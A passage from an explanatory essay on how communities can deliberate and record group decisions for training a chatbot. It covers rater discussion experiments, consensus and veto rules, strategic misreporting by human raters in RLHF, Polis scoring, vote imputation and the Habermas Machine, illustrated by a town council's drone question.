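Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, used discussion only where it seemed likely to help. Raters marked a range of acceptable scores for each item. A wide range meant that a rater was unsure, while ranges that barely overlapped meant that raters disagreed. The procedure adds context to items that raters are unsure about and sends disputed items to groups of two or three for discussion. Each group had to write a guideline for similar cases. Forty people held discussions, and 150 others rated 50 pairs of words for similarity or 50 online comments for toxicity. Some of the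 150 had the guidelines, some had extra context and some had neither.

The guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments, but had no significant effect across all items. A tenth of 50 is only five items, and because Chen and Zhang picked them for their extreme scores, disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat on a second measurement anyway. But disagreement on the same items did not fall significantly when new raters received extra context instead, so the guidelines probably caused some of the reduction.

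The raters in this experiment had not taken part in any discussion and only read guidelines that other people had written. A language model would be in much the same position. Some guidelines worked poorly outside the discussions that produced them. One, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", applies to few comments. Another warned against condescending statements, which leaves room for raters to disagree about what is condescending. A council that writes a rule while discussing one drone should therefore see what the rule implies for other cases before a developer applies it to them.

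### Wikipedia editors label their own data

Crowd workers usually meet only once, but the Wikipedia editors in *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) already had a shared project and a way of settling disputes. The software lets them label edits as damaging or harmless, and as made in good or bad faith. Each editor gives an individual label and can mark it as low-confidence. The editors then discuss the case and settle on a "primary" label for the group. Wikibench keeps both kinds of label, so later users can tell a unanimous decision from a contested one.

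Twelve editors labelled 757 edits in this way. They disagreed about one edit that split a link in two. Some called it damaging because it broke a Wikipedia style guideline, while others replied that it made the text easier to read and that the guideline was not strictly mandatory. Both sides were confident, so more information about the edit would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

To check the primary labels, Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits on which Wikibench's labels differed from those of an older system, in which one editor labeled each edit alone. Five other editors discussed these edits without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's more often than the older system's. The check is useful but small, and it covers only edits on which the two systems differed. Discussion also had less influence on the dataset than its design suggests, since 43%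 of the edits were labeled by only one person. The twelve editors had no mandate to decide for Wikipedia as a whole.

The dataset changed the ranking of two AI models that detect damaging edits. The Wikimedia Foundation had developed one of them, Revert-Risk, to replace the older ORES. Revert-Risk did better on the developers' own test, which treated past reversals of edits as the correct answers. But ORES did better against the editors' labels, scoring 0.84 to Revert-Risk's 0.79. (The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen damaging edit as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one.) Editors reverse edits for many reasons, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the edit was damaging. In one edit war, a vandal kept reversing an edit made to counter the vandalism, and Revert-Risk flagged the helpful edit.

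### Why discussion can stop majorities from running in a circle

Discussion can make a group's preferences easier to combine even when nobody changes their favourite. Social choice theorists call rankings single-peaked if they fit the pattern in Duncan Black's result, where each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. In the drone question, the replies run from permissive (A) to strict (C), so a ranking is single-peaked if it doesn't put the middle reply, B (land when the families walk), last.

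The drone replies show why majorities cannot form a cycle when everyone's ranking has this shape. Suppose a majority prefers A to B. None of these people ranks B last, so they all rank A first, B second and C last. A majority therefore prefers A to C, which prevents a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same argument, starting with a majority that prefers C to B, rules out the reverse cycle. With more options and no ties, any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, which this argument rules out.

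Three equal factions with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce a cycle. The third faction ranks B last, perhaps because its members fear that a drone landing near the crowd could hurt someone. If they learn in a meeting that the landing field is a mile away and change their ranking to C-B-A, each faction still has the same first choice, but B now beats both A and C by two to one.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether this happens in practice. They used Deliberative Polls, in which organisers interview a random sample of the public, bring them together for a weekend and interview them again at the end. Participants read balanced briefings, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. The researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings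 were all single-peaked on one line. With three options and no ties, this share is always at least two-thirds, and it is exactly two-thirds for the three factions in the cycle.

The share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention beforehand and among participants who knew more at the end. Agreement about which policy to choose did not generally increase, so the change was not just a drift towards one opinion. List and colleagues suggest that people came to see a question in the same terms, for example as a trade-off between cheap energy and clean energy. They also consider that people may have copied the rankings of politicians they identify with. The larger gains among better-informed participants fit the first explanation better, but they don't rule out the second.

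In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) note that some critics of deliberation consider full consensus too demanding and hostile to pluralism. They argue that even agreeing only on what the question is about is demanding and can exclude minority views. In the town, a member who thinks the drone question is about the dignity of the dead may not accept placing the options on a line from permissive to strict. Fewer cycles in the group's preferences would still help a developer, because a single reward score cannot represent cycles.

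### Herding and polarisation

People may also change their answers because of what others think, without learning anything about the question. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions several times. Among those who could see other students' estimates between rounds, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. In a 2013 study of a news website, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments a single upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote such a comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A labelling tool that displays earlier votes could have the same effect on judgments of chatbot replies.

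Discussion can also polarise groups, moving members further in the direction they already leaned. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the anonymous answers people gave afterwards. One likely reason is that people in like-minded groups mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. They may also want to appear at least as committed as their neighbours.

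Deliberative Polls reduce these risks by mixing people at random, briefing them on both sides of the argument and having moderators stop anyone from dominating. A community can use the briefings and the moderator, but it cannot mix its members with strangers and still make its own decision. The families' council at the procession probably resembles the Colorado groups more than a random sample of the public. Time limits may increase the risks. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research by Kiesler and Sproull in which time limits reduced the number of arguments people exchanged and tended to polarise the discussion.

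Polarisation does not by itself invalidate a group's decision. A council may become stricter about drones because its members heard a good reason, and it is entitled to act on that reason. But the decision is poor evidence of what the members thought before the discussion, and it may not last if they changed position mainly to avoid looking disloyal.

### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people respond to one another without meeting. Each participant privately gives an answer and a reason. A facilitator summarises the answers without names and sends the summary back, and everyone may then revise their own. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds or when all agree. A niece can see that other members share her doubts without revealing to her uncle that she has any. The facilitator has a good deal of power, however,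 because participants see only the reasons that the facilitator passes on. (Developers have begun to use AI mediators for similar work.)

Le Pira, Inturri and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning*, ran two rounds with seven people ranking five ways to promote cycling in Catania, Sicily. Before the second round, each person saw the range that contained the middle half of the group's answers, and the facilitator asked them to align their own answers with it. Agreement with the group's ranking rose from 0.74 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ranking stayed the same. Each person's ranking ordered ten pairs of options, so the rise means that 63 of the 70 pairs matched the group's order instead of 61. One participant had given the environment a weight of 0.56, just outside the range of 0.14 to 0.54, and lowered it to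 0.50.

Anonymity protected these participants from one another, but the request to align pushed them all towards the middle. A community that uses Delphi could show members the reasons behind the answers as well as the range, and tell them they are free to stay outside that range. It would also need to end with a vote or another accepted procedure, because a set of revised private answers is not a group decision.

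### A protocol for collecting group decisions

A workable procedure can combine the protections of separate judgment with the benefits of a meeting. It has five stages.

| Stage | What to collect | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgment | Each member's favourite reply, every reply they could accept, their confidence and a short reason | Questions that need no meeting; missing context; replies nobody thought to offer |
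| Discussion | New facts, new replies, and what the members disagree about | Misunderstandings; disputes that talking does not resolve |
| Group decision | The result under the group's own rule, including "no decision" | Whether the group has settled the question at all |
| Recorded reasons | Conditions, the grounds for the decision, and objections | How far the decision applies to other cases |
| Private check | Whether the record is right, whether the member agrees, and whether they held anything back | Errors in the record; hidden dissent; pressure |

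On the council's first question, about filming the procession, three of the nine members prefer a referral to the council office in the first stage. During the discussion, the members work out the compromise reply about asking the families first, and the council adopts it under its usual rule for closing a discussion. Each member then answers the private check. If two still prefer a referral but confirm that the council decided otherwise, the decision stands. If four say they kept quiet because the mayor seemed impatient, the developer should ask the council to look at the question again before using the decision in training.

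The first and last stages are most useful together. If several members have joined the original majority and the record contains no new fact or argument, herding is a likely explanation. If the group has moved further in the direction it already leaned, it may have polarised. A private check alone would miss this, because the Colorado participants gave more extreme answers even in private. Asking some of the questions again a few months later, in different words, would show whether members' views have settled.

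Meetings cost more than separate labels, even with crowd workers. Chen and Zhang paid each person $20 for an hour-long session of ten discussions, or about $2 per item, compared with 30 to 50 cents for rating an item alone. Discussing only the disputed items, as they did, would save money, but people who agree when rating alone may all be making the same mistake. A group could therefore also discuss a few randomly chosen items on which everyone seemed to agree.

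None of these experiments trained a language model on group decisions. Chen and Zhang gave their guidelines to human raters, and Kuo and colleagues used the editors' labels to compare two existing classifiers. Models are routinely trained on private labels, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that trained models on raters' written explanations. The experiments did not test whether a model learns more from one group decision with its reasons than from nine separate labels, or how many decisions it would need. They also do not show how much weight a decision should get when the private check finds strong dissent.

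In a small group, the private check risks revealing who disagrees. If a developer tells a council of three that one member secretly disagrees, the other two may easily work out who it is. The members should agree in advance who will see the answers. It is safer for someone outside the group to read them and report only whether the question needs another meeting.

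## Consensus rules and how to record objections

The group-decision stage of that protocol uses the group's own rule, and many groups would call theirs "consensus". The word covers several rules, which can give different results for the same set of opinions.

Suppose the mayor and the nine councillors have finished discussing drones at the memorial procession, and someone proposes reply B, which allows flying but asks the visitor to land when the families start to walk. Seven people support it. Two would rather let the drone fly throughout but will accept B. The tenth objects that a visitor can't know when the families will start.

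| Rule | A proposal passes if | Result for reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member says yes | Fails, with seven in favour |
| Consensus minus one | All members but one at least accept it | Passes despite the objection |
| Consent | Nobody has an objection that the group counts as valid | Waits until the group has dealt with the objection |
| Supermajority after discussion | A fixed share votes for it, such as two-thirds or 80% | Passes at two-thirds; at 80%, needs a vote from one of the reluctant two |
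| Convenor's finding | The chair finds that the group has agreed, or has answered every objection | Depends on whether anyone has answered the objection |

If a dataset says only "decided by consensus", its users can't tell whether the council answered the tenth member, overrode them or never asked.

### How Quakers, engineers and Wikipedia editors close a discussion

Quakers do not vote in their business meetings. The clerk, who chairs, drafts a minute of what the meeting seems to have decided and reads it out. Quakers in Britain's *The sense of the meeting* explains that voting would emphasise divisions and get in the way of seeking God's will. Accepting a minute expresses confidence in the process more than sudden agreement by everyone, so a minority may still disagree. The clerk judges when to offer the minute, but among Quakers in Britain the meeting decides whether it is right. In some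 Quaker traditions, a member who cannot support a minute may "stand aside", and the clerk records this. Under New York Yearly Meeting's *General Business Procedures*, if a meeting cannot unite on a minute, the old policy stands and the meeting drops or defers the subject.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has participants but no members, so it has no way to determine who is entitled to vote. Its working groups instead look for "rough consensus", which means that the group has considered and answered every objection, though it need not have accommodated them all (Resnick, 2014, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*). Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" because asking whether everyone is happy with A invites complaints about taste. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for each option to find out where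 to start the discussion. An objector can appeal against the chair's finding.

Two of Resnick's examples show how little the number of supporters matters. In one, a hundred people approve a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the other, a man loses an argument about an algorithm and recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages of support. If they have nothing new to add, the chair may find rough consensus against all of them. Resnick complains that working groups often just count heads.

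Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the quality of an argument matters more than how many people make it, and "I just don't like it" usually counts for nothing.

In sociocracy, a method of running organisations that the Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed at his family's electrical firm, groups decide by consent. A proposal passes, even if some members dislike it, unless a member has a "paramount" objection, roughly a reasoned case that the proposal would harm the group's work. The group treats a valid objection as a reason to improve the proposal. In the town, the tenth member's objection might lead the council to change the wording to "land when the band stops playing", since that is when the families set off.

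All three methods that demand reasons give power to whoever judges those reasons. A widow who cannot bear the noise of a drone has a serious objection, but an impatient chair could dismiss it as a matter of taste. A group should therefore agree beforehand on what makes an objection valid, and let the objector appeal to someone other than the chair.

### When silence counts as agreement

In an interview with Novak in *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives*, the French sociologist Philippe Urfalino describes "apparent consensus", a rule that groups often use without noticing. After some discussion, someone with authority proposes what seems to be the conclusion. If a few people approve and the rest say nothing, the proposal becomes the decision. If anyone objects, even mildly, the discussion resumes until someone makes a proposal that nobody contests.

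Urfalino credits the first description of the rule to the political scientists Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff, who spent a year observing the meetings of a Swiss political party. About a third of the roughly 200 decisions fitted none of the types they had expected. Urfalino found the same rule in the French commission that approved medicines, which used it until the early 2000s. Some of the commission's experts thought it right for a specialist in the disease to have more influence than they did, which a vote would not have allowed.

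Under this rule, nobody needs to know how many members favour the proposal. Silence can mean approval, reservations, uncertainty, trust in someone else's judgment, or opposition that a member cannot put into words. Members may also stay silent for tactical reasons. Novak found that governments in the Council of the European Union often hide their disagreement because they do not want to publicise a defeat.

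Silence is most informative when everyone has seen the proposal and can easily object. Some open-source software projects use "lazy consensus", which MEDLab's *Lazy consensus* describes as presuming that a proposal passes unless someone explicitly objects. This works for a small change that the project can reverse. But online, silence may mean only that nobody was looking. Wikipedia's page on silence and consensus says that a consensus presumed from silence "evaporates" when an editor objects. A developer that emails a draft reply to ten councillors and hears nothing for a week has no grounds to record that all ten agreed.

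### Why large groups get stuck

If each of $n$ members independently blocks a proposal with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each member independently objects with probability $p = 0.05$ and one objection is enough to block, a group of 12 is blocked 46% of the time and a group of 100 more than 99% of the time. Under consensus minus one, where blocking takes two objectors, the group of 12 is blocked only 12% of the time, but the group of 100 is still blocked 96% of the time. Under an 80% threshold, the group of 100 would almost never be blocked, because more than 20 people would have to object at once.

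Discussion can lower each person's chance of blocking. If it falls to 0.01, the group of 12 is stuck 11% of the time, but the group of 100 is still stuck 63% of the time. Amendments help more than these figures suggest, because objections are rarely independent. If eight people object to the drone reply for the same reason, one change of wording may satisfy all eight. A group can also try again. If each new version had the same independent 46% chance of failing, the group of 12 would reject three in a row less than 10% of the time. Later versions may be harder to pass, though, because they face the objections that earlier changes could not resolve.

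At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a decision passes by consensus if no member present formally objects, and any of the 166 members can veto it (Van den Bossche, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*). If each member objected independently with probability $p = 0.05$, 99.98% of proposals would fail. One reason that some pass is that many members are too weak to object. *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus* (Krick, 2017) cites research showing that only large trading powers can withstand the pressure on a lone objector for long. In families and clans, older members' objections often count for more than younger members'. A consensus rule may therefore work in a large group partly because most people don't dare to use their veto.

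Large groups can instead meet in layers. *The Quaker Handbook*, from Quakers in New Zealand, describes how local groups handle their own affairs while monthly meetings deal with regional ones. The monthly meetings normally discuss the yearly meeting's agenda in advance and send their minutes to one another. In sociocracy, each group's leader and an elected representative also sit in the group above, which needs the consent of both.

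Suppose 100 people divide into ten groups of ten, and each group sends one delegate to a council. If each delegate independently blocks with probability 0.05, the council is stuck 40% of the time. If delegates must block whenever anyone in their group objects, and each person independently objects with probability 0.05, the chance is above 99%. Using delegates helps when the small groups resolve most objections themselves or trust their delegates to accept a compromise. The developer should record the delegates' instructions, because a delegate's yes is weaker evidence of the group's agreement if the group never saw the final wording.

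### Who gains from a deadlock

The main objection to vetoes is that they favour the status quo and reward stubbornness. A member who is content with things as they are only has to refuse, while those who want a change have to persuade everyone.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As a rule requires more members to agree, decisions place less of a burden on people who opposed them, and under unanimity they place none. But reaching a decision takes more time and bargaining, and this effort rises steeply near unanimity because each remaining member can hold out for a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock recommended the rule that minimises the burden on opponents and the effort of deciding, added together, which need not be majority rule.

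Douglas Rae objected that people also lose when a proposal they wanted fails. In a 1969 article, he imagined someone choosing a rule without knowing what future proposals will be, and so equally likely to favour or oppose each one. This person wants to avoid seeing proposals they like fail and ones they dislike pass. Majority rule minimises the total number of these losses. In a group of nine whose votes are like independent coin flips, each member is on the losing side 36% of the time under majority rule, 39% if a proposal needs six votes and almost 50% under unanimity.

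Rae gave equal weight to the loss from having an unwanted proposal pass and the loss from having a wanted one fail. Defenders of vetoes can reply that these losses often differ. For the same nine people, leaving aside the burden of bargaining, the best threshold depends on how much worse the first loss is than the second.

| An unwanted decision is worse than a missed one by a factor of | Best threshold |
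|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 5 of 9 |
| 1.25 to 2 | 6 of 9 |
| 2 to 3.5 | 7 of 9 |
| 3.5 to 8 | 8 of 9 |
| More than 8 | 9 of 9 |

A group can reasonably choose its rule by considering whether a mistake could be undone. A veto is easy to justify for the private words of the families' ceremony, because nobody can make them private again once the chatbot reveals them. A majority vote is enough for the chatbot's description of the band, since the council can correct a bad description the next week.

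Both arguments depend on what happens when a proposal fails. A town council that deadlocks over parking keeps the rules an earlier council made, but if it deadlocks over a chatbot, the chatbot keeps behaving as the developer trained it to. If the model already gives drone pilots launching instructions (reply A), a single councillor who likes A can keep it by blocking every alternative. The developer also gains, because it keeps the behaviour it chose without extra work. High thresholds have a similar effect. In Snohomish County, the recommendation against replacing whole departments with AI fell one point short of the threshold, so the county remained free to replace them.

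A group can reduce this advantage by choosing the fallback before it debates the question. For drones, the chatbot could refer visitors to the council office until the council decides. The fallback can differ from the status quo. The Wikipedia essay *What "no consensus" means* notes that the result of a failed discussion depends on the subject. When editors cannot agree whether to delete an article, it normally stays, but they remove disputed external links until there is a consensus to include them. A group could choose the safer option in each case, such as keeping the ceremony's words private.

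Another common remedy is to hold a majority vote if consensus fails. Krick points out that this removes the veto, since the majority can wait for the vote. In 2014 David Cameron, then the British prime minister, opposed the European Council's candidate for president of the European Commission. The council normally decided by consensus, but it could propose a candidate to the European Parliament by qualified majority, and it outvoted him. The threat of a vote encourages compromise and discourages stubbornness, but a group that falls back on majority rule should not tell its minorities that they have a veto.

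### Exaggeration and strategic blocking

An and Du warn that annotators can act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their labels. Annotators may, for example, misreport what they want. In the original drone rankings, B's Borda score of 0.70 beat A's 0.60, although six people put A first. If three of those six falsely rank C above B, B's score falls to 0.55 and A wins.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for combining different people's rewards are not strategyproof. In one of its examples, adapted here to replies, the first rater values only usefulness and the second values only tact. The first reply scores 0.5 on both, while the second scores 0.75 on usefulness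 and 0 on tact. If both raters report honestly, the first reply has a total value of 1 and the second 0.75, so the method picks the first. If the first rater pretends to dislike tact as much as she likes usefulness, her reported value for the first reply falls to 0. Its total drops to 0.5, below the second reply's 0.75, so the method picks the second, which she prefers.

However, removing raters' incentive to misreport their preferences can lead to worse results for the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value. Their proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. As they apply it, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can serve the group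 badly.

They avoid this worst case by assuming that a model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method fits a separate reward for each rater and takes the median weight on each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. A rater whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by claiming a more extreme view. If each rater provides enough varied comparisons, lying gains almost nothing. If there are also many raters, the result approaches the best average. But a model often cannot become more useful without becoming less tactful, as in the example, so the assumption may fail on the questions that people most want to manipulate.

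Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which of two replies each person prefers. When labels are pooled, a rater who slightly prefers A might honestly choose it in 60% of similar comparisons, but choosing it every time would move the average five times as far from an even split. Their method counts one vote for A in both cases, so exaggerating has no effect.

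One such method picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that it can do extremely badly when a few people care a great deal and most people mildly prefer the opposite, as the families' relatives might find with drones. But the loss was limited in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. Their guarantee applies when a model chooses between two replies at a time, so it would not stop the three people from burying B when a developer picks the highest-scoring of three options.

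Meetings are open to manipulation too. Allan Gibbard's 1973 version of the voting theorem applies to any procedure without an element of chance that has at least three possible outcomes, however much its members talk. A councillor who wants A can keep objecting to B until the others give up. Resnick calls this capitulation and does not count it as consensus, because nobody has answered the objection that the others dropped. He also rejects "horse-trading", in which two people with sound objections to each other's proposals both drop their objections, so the group adopts two flawed proposals.

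Asking for reasons makes bluffing harder but doesn't prevent it, since a clever member can invent a reason. A single decision rarely shows whether an objection was sincere. Over many decisions, the group may notice that a member withdraws objections whenever they get something in return, but only if it keeps a record of withdrawn objections.

### What to write down

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) defines a decision as the combination of its inputs, rule and outcome. Two decisions with the same inputs and outcome are different if their rules differ, because people also care how a group decides. A community needs to record a little more than these three things. Here is a record for the drone question, after the council has changed the wording.

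| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How should the chatbot answer a visitor who wants to fly a drone over the memorial procession? |
| Rule | Consent. An objection is valid if it gives a reason concerning safety, the families or the reply's clarity. The members present judge validity. If there is no decision, the chatbot refers visitors to the council office. |
| Membership | The mayor and nine councillors; all ten present |
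| Outcome | Adopted: the visitor may fly but should land when the band stops playing |
| Reasons | The route is public. The families should be able to walk without a drone overhead. |
| Objections | 1. Visitors can't tell when the families will start. Resolved by naming the band as the signal. 2. The council does not control the airspace. Answered: the reply makes a request and does not claim legal force. The member still disagrees but does not block. |
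| Abstentions | One member stood aside because of the second objection |
| Review date | One month after the next procession |

The record lists objections without the objectors' names. Krick reports that representatives in international bodies often stay silent for fear of criticism at home, and councillors may fear the same from their neighbours. Members can ask to have their names recorded with their objections.

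The objections also help to show how far the decision extends. If next year's procession has no band, the council's signal no longer exists, and anyone who reads the first objection can see that answering it requires a new signal. Under a consent rule, a member who regrets the decision would need everyone's consent to change it, so any other member could keep it in place. If the decision expires on its review date unless the council renews it, its supporters have to make the case again.

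The outcome field needs at least four values: adopted, rejected, indifferent and no decision. "Indifferent" means that the council considered two replies and would accept either. "No decision" means that it could not settle the question under its rule. The two should not both be recorded as a tie, with half a win for each reply, because the Bradley–Terry fit would then give the replies equal scores, and a model that started out giving them equally often would continue to do so. That is harmless if the council doesn't mind which of two descriptions of the band visitors see. But if the council deadlocked between launching instructions and a ban on drones, the chatbot would help half the pilots and turn the other half away, a policy that nobody on the council had proposed.

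A deadlock also differs from having no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that many individual labels don't reflect a settled view, but every member of a deadlocked council may have strong, settled views. Averaging those views into a middling score would misrepresent every member.

If the developer left undecided questions out of training, the chatbot would answer them with its default behaviour, and the developer would in effect have decided them without the council. The record must therefore also include a fallback answer, so that a pilot who asks while the council is still debating gets the address of the council office.

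## Software that looks for statements a group can endorse

Before a group can accept or block a proposal, somebody has to write one. Any member of a ten-person council can do this, but in a town of several thousand, residents may offer hundreds of suggestions, and nobody has time to read them all. Several kinds of software now search for statements that many people would endorse, or write such statements themselves. A developer could train a chatbot on these statements, but would first need to know whether residents voted for them or a model predicted that they would. Neither necessarily means that the town has decided anything.

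### Polis: votes, clusters and a product

Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, collects short statements and participants' votes on them. Organisers pose a question and can add a few opening statements. Participants then vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. They can submit their own statements but cannot reply to one another. In Taiwan, a group of civic technologists used Polis for a national discussion of how to regulate Uber.

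Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills every remaining gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, using a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike land close together.
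3. It divides the people on the map into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
4. It scores each statement by how well every cluster supports it.

The score is called group-informed consensus. If $A_g$ people in cluster $g$ agree with a statement and $N_g$ people in that cluster voted on it, the score is the product over all clusters of

$$\frac{1+A_g}{2+N_g}$$

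Each factor estimates the chance that a member of the cluster agrees. The added 1 and 2 set this estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and have little effect once many people have voted.

Suppose 100 residents of the town vote on what its chatbot should say about drones, and Polis finds a cluster of 80 and a cluster of 20, the smaller one mostly from the families who walk in the procession. The statement that the chatbot should explain where to launch has 90% support in the large cluster and 10% in the small one. The statement that it should ask pilots to land when the band stops playing has 70% support in both. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, the results are as follows.

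| Statement | Cluster of 80 | Cluster of 20 | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain where to launch | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Ask pilots to land | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

With the added numbers, the products are 0.12 and 0.47, so Polis ranks the second statement well above the first, although a plain count would put the first ahead. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the formula is meant to let even one small, united cluster keep a statement from scoring highly.

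According to the same page, scores depend on the clusters. If the software had instead split these 100 people into two clusters of 50, with the supporters of each statement spread evenly between them, the first statement would score 0.55 and the second 0.49, so their order would reverse without anyone changing a vote.

Oddly, the product can also be higher when support is less even across clusters. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with clusters of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. If the statement has 60% support in both clusters, its score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small cluster support it but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, its score rises to 0.43, even though most of the large cluster does not support it. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product,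 so the even split scores higher. Its organisers usually name the groups in advance, as they did for a project with Israelis and Palestinians.

Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of just one. They use every other statement to split the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, score the first statement on each split, and average the results. A statement about drones would then do well if it had support from both sides on parking, both sides on noise and so on. On real voting data, they found their measures much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method.

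Even a better measure of support doesn't decide what a group will adopt. Small and colleagues describe Polis as producing a map for later processes to use, and a resident who clicks "agree" may just find an idea sensible, without knowing that a chatbot will follow it. A town could turn the votes into a decision by announcing a rule beforehand, for example that a statement passes with 70% support in every cluster. It would also have to agree on who draws the clusters. Researchers who later used Polis to write a constitution for a language model had the same problem of turning votes into adopted principles.

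### Filling in the votes that nobody cast

In a large consultation, the table of votes is almost entirely empty. The Eurhope consultation on the future of Europe attracted 54,421 people and 4,366 proposals, but participants cast less than 0.4% of the possible votes. Polis fills in missing votes with averages only to place people on its map, so the averages affect the clusters but not the agreement counted within them. Other software predicts how each person would have cast their missing votes and reports the completed table.

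*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, September 2026) showed that good predictions of individual votes can still give a false picture of the group. For example, suppose 80 residents would support a statement and 20 would oppose it. One method predicts 75% of the supporters and 75% of the opponents correctly. It counts 60 supporters and 5 opponents as saying yes, so it estimates support at 65%. A second method predicts 70 supporters and 10 opponents correctly. Its ten errors in each direction cancel out, so it estimates support at exactly 80%. The first method is better by the usual measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for supporters and opponents (75% against about 69%). But under an 80% threshold like Snohomish County's, its estimate would make the statement fail.

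Lequeu and colleagues hid some of the votes in 14 consultations and tested several methods of filling them in. For each statement, they checked whether the approval rate in the completed table fell within the range that the real votes made statistically plausible. Balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in how often a method passed this check. No method passed it for as many as 95% of the statements in any consultation. Giving the methods more votes per person made them more accurate but hardly changed how often they passed, so longer voting sessions may not solve the problem.

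The check is strict for popular statements, because thousands of votes leave only a narrow plausible range. The errors within separate groups are harder to excuse. In the three consultations with data on people's age, gender and politics, Lequeu and colleagues compared predicted and real approval within each group and took the largest error for each statement. For the best method, these largest errors averaged 21.7 percentage points. Small numbers of test votes may explain some of that, but an error this large could easily make a group's opposition look like consent. A developer that uses a completed table should at least keep the predicted votes separate from the real ones.

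### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Polis can only rank statements that participants have written, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts new ones from people's opinions, much as the facilitator does in a Delphi process. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

It grew out of an experiment that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues ran with 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 groups (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022). Each member privately wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate. Unlike the reward models in ordinary RLHF, it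 took the person's written opinion as an input, so it could give the same text a different score for each member.

To choose a candidate, the researchers combined the members' predicted scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$ with a formula from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the average score, at $\alpha = 1$ the researchers used the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows the result approaches the score of the least satisfied member. Suppose three people would score one statement 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and all score a second statement 0.6. Ranking by the average puts the first ahead, 0.67 to 0.60, while ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 0.6 to 0.2. In practice, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable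 difference to the average or lowest rating people gave.

Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of models given only instructions and no special training more than 70% of the time. In 40.8% of rounds on questions that had divided a group, every member at least "somewhat agreed" with the same candidate statement. The model also used what people had written. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the statement less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. Participants preferred their favourite machine-written statement to their favourite among the other members' opinions 65% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because Bakker and colleagues had not asked anyone to write a compromise.

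Two years later, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presented the full Habermas Machine, which uses rankings instead of scores and adds a round of criticism.

| Step | What happens | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
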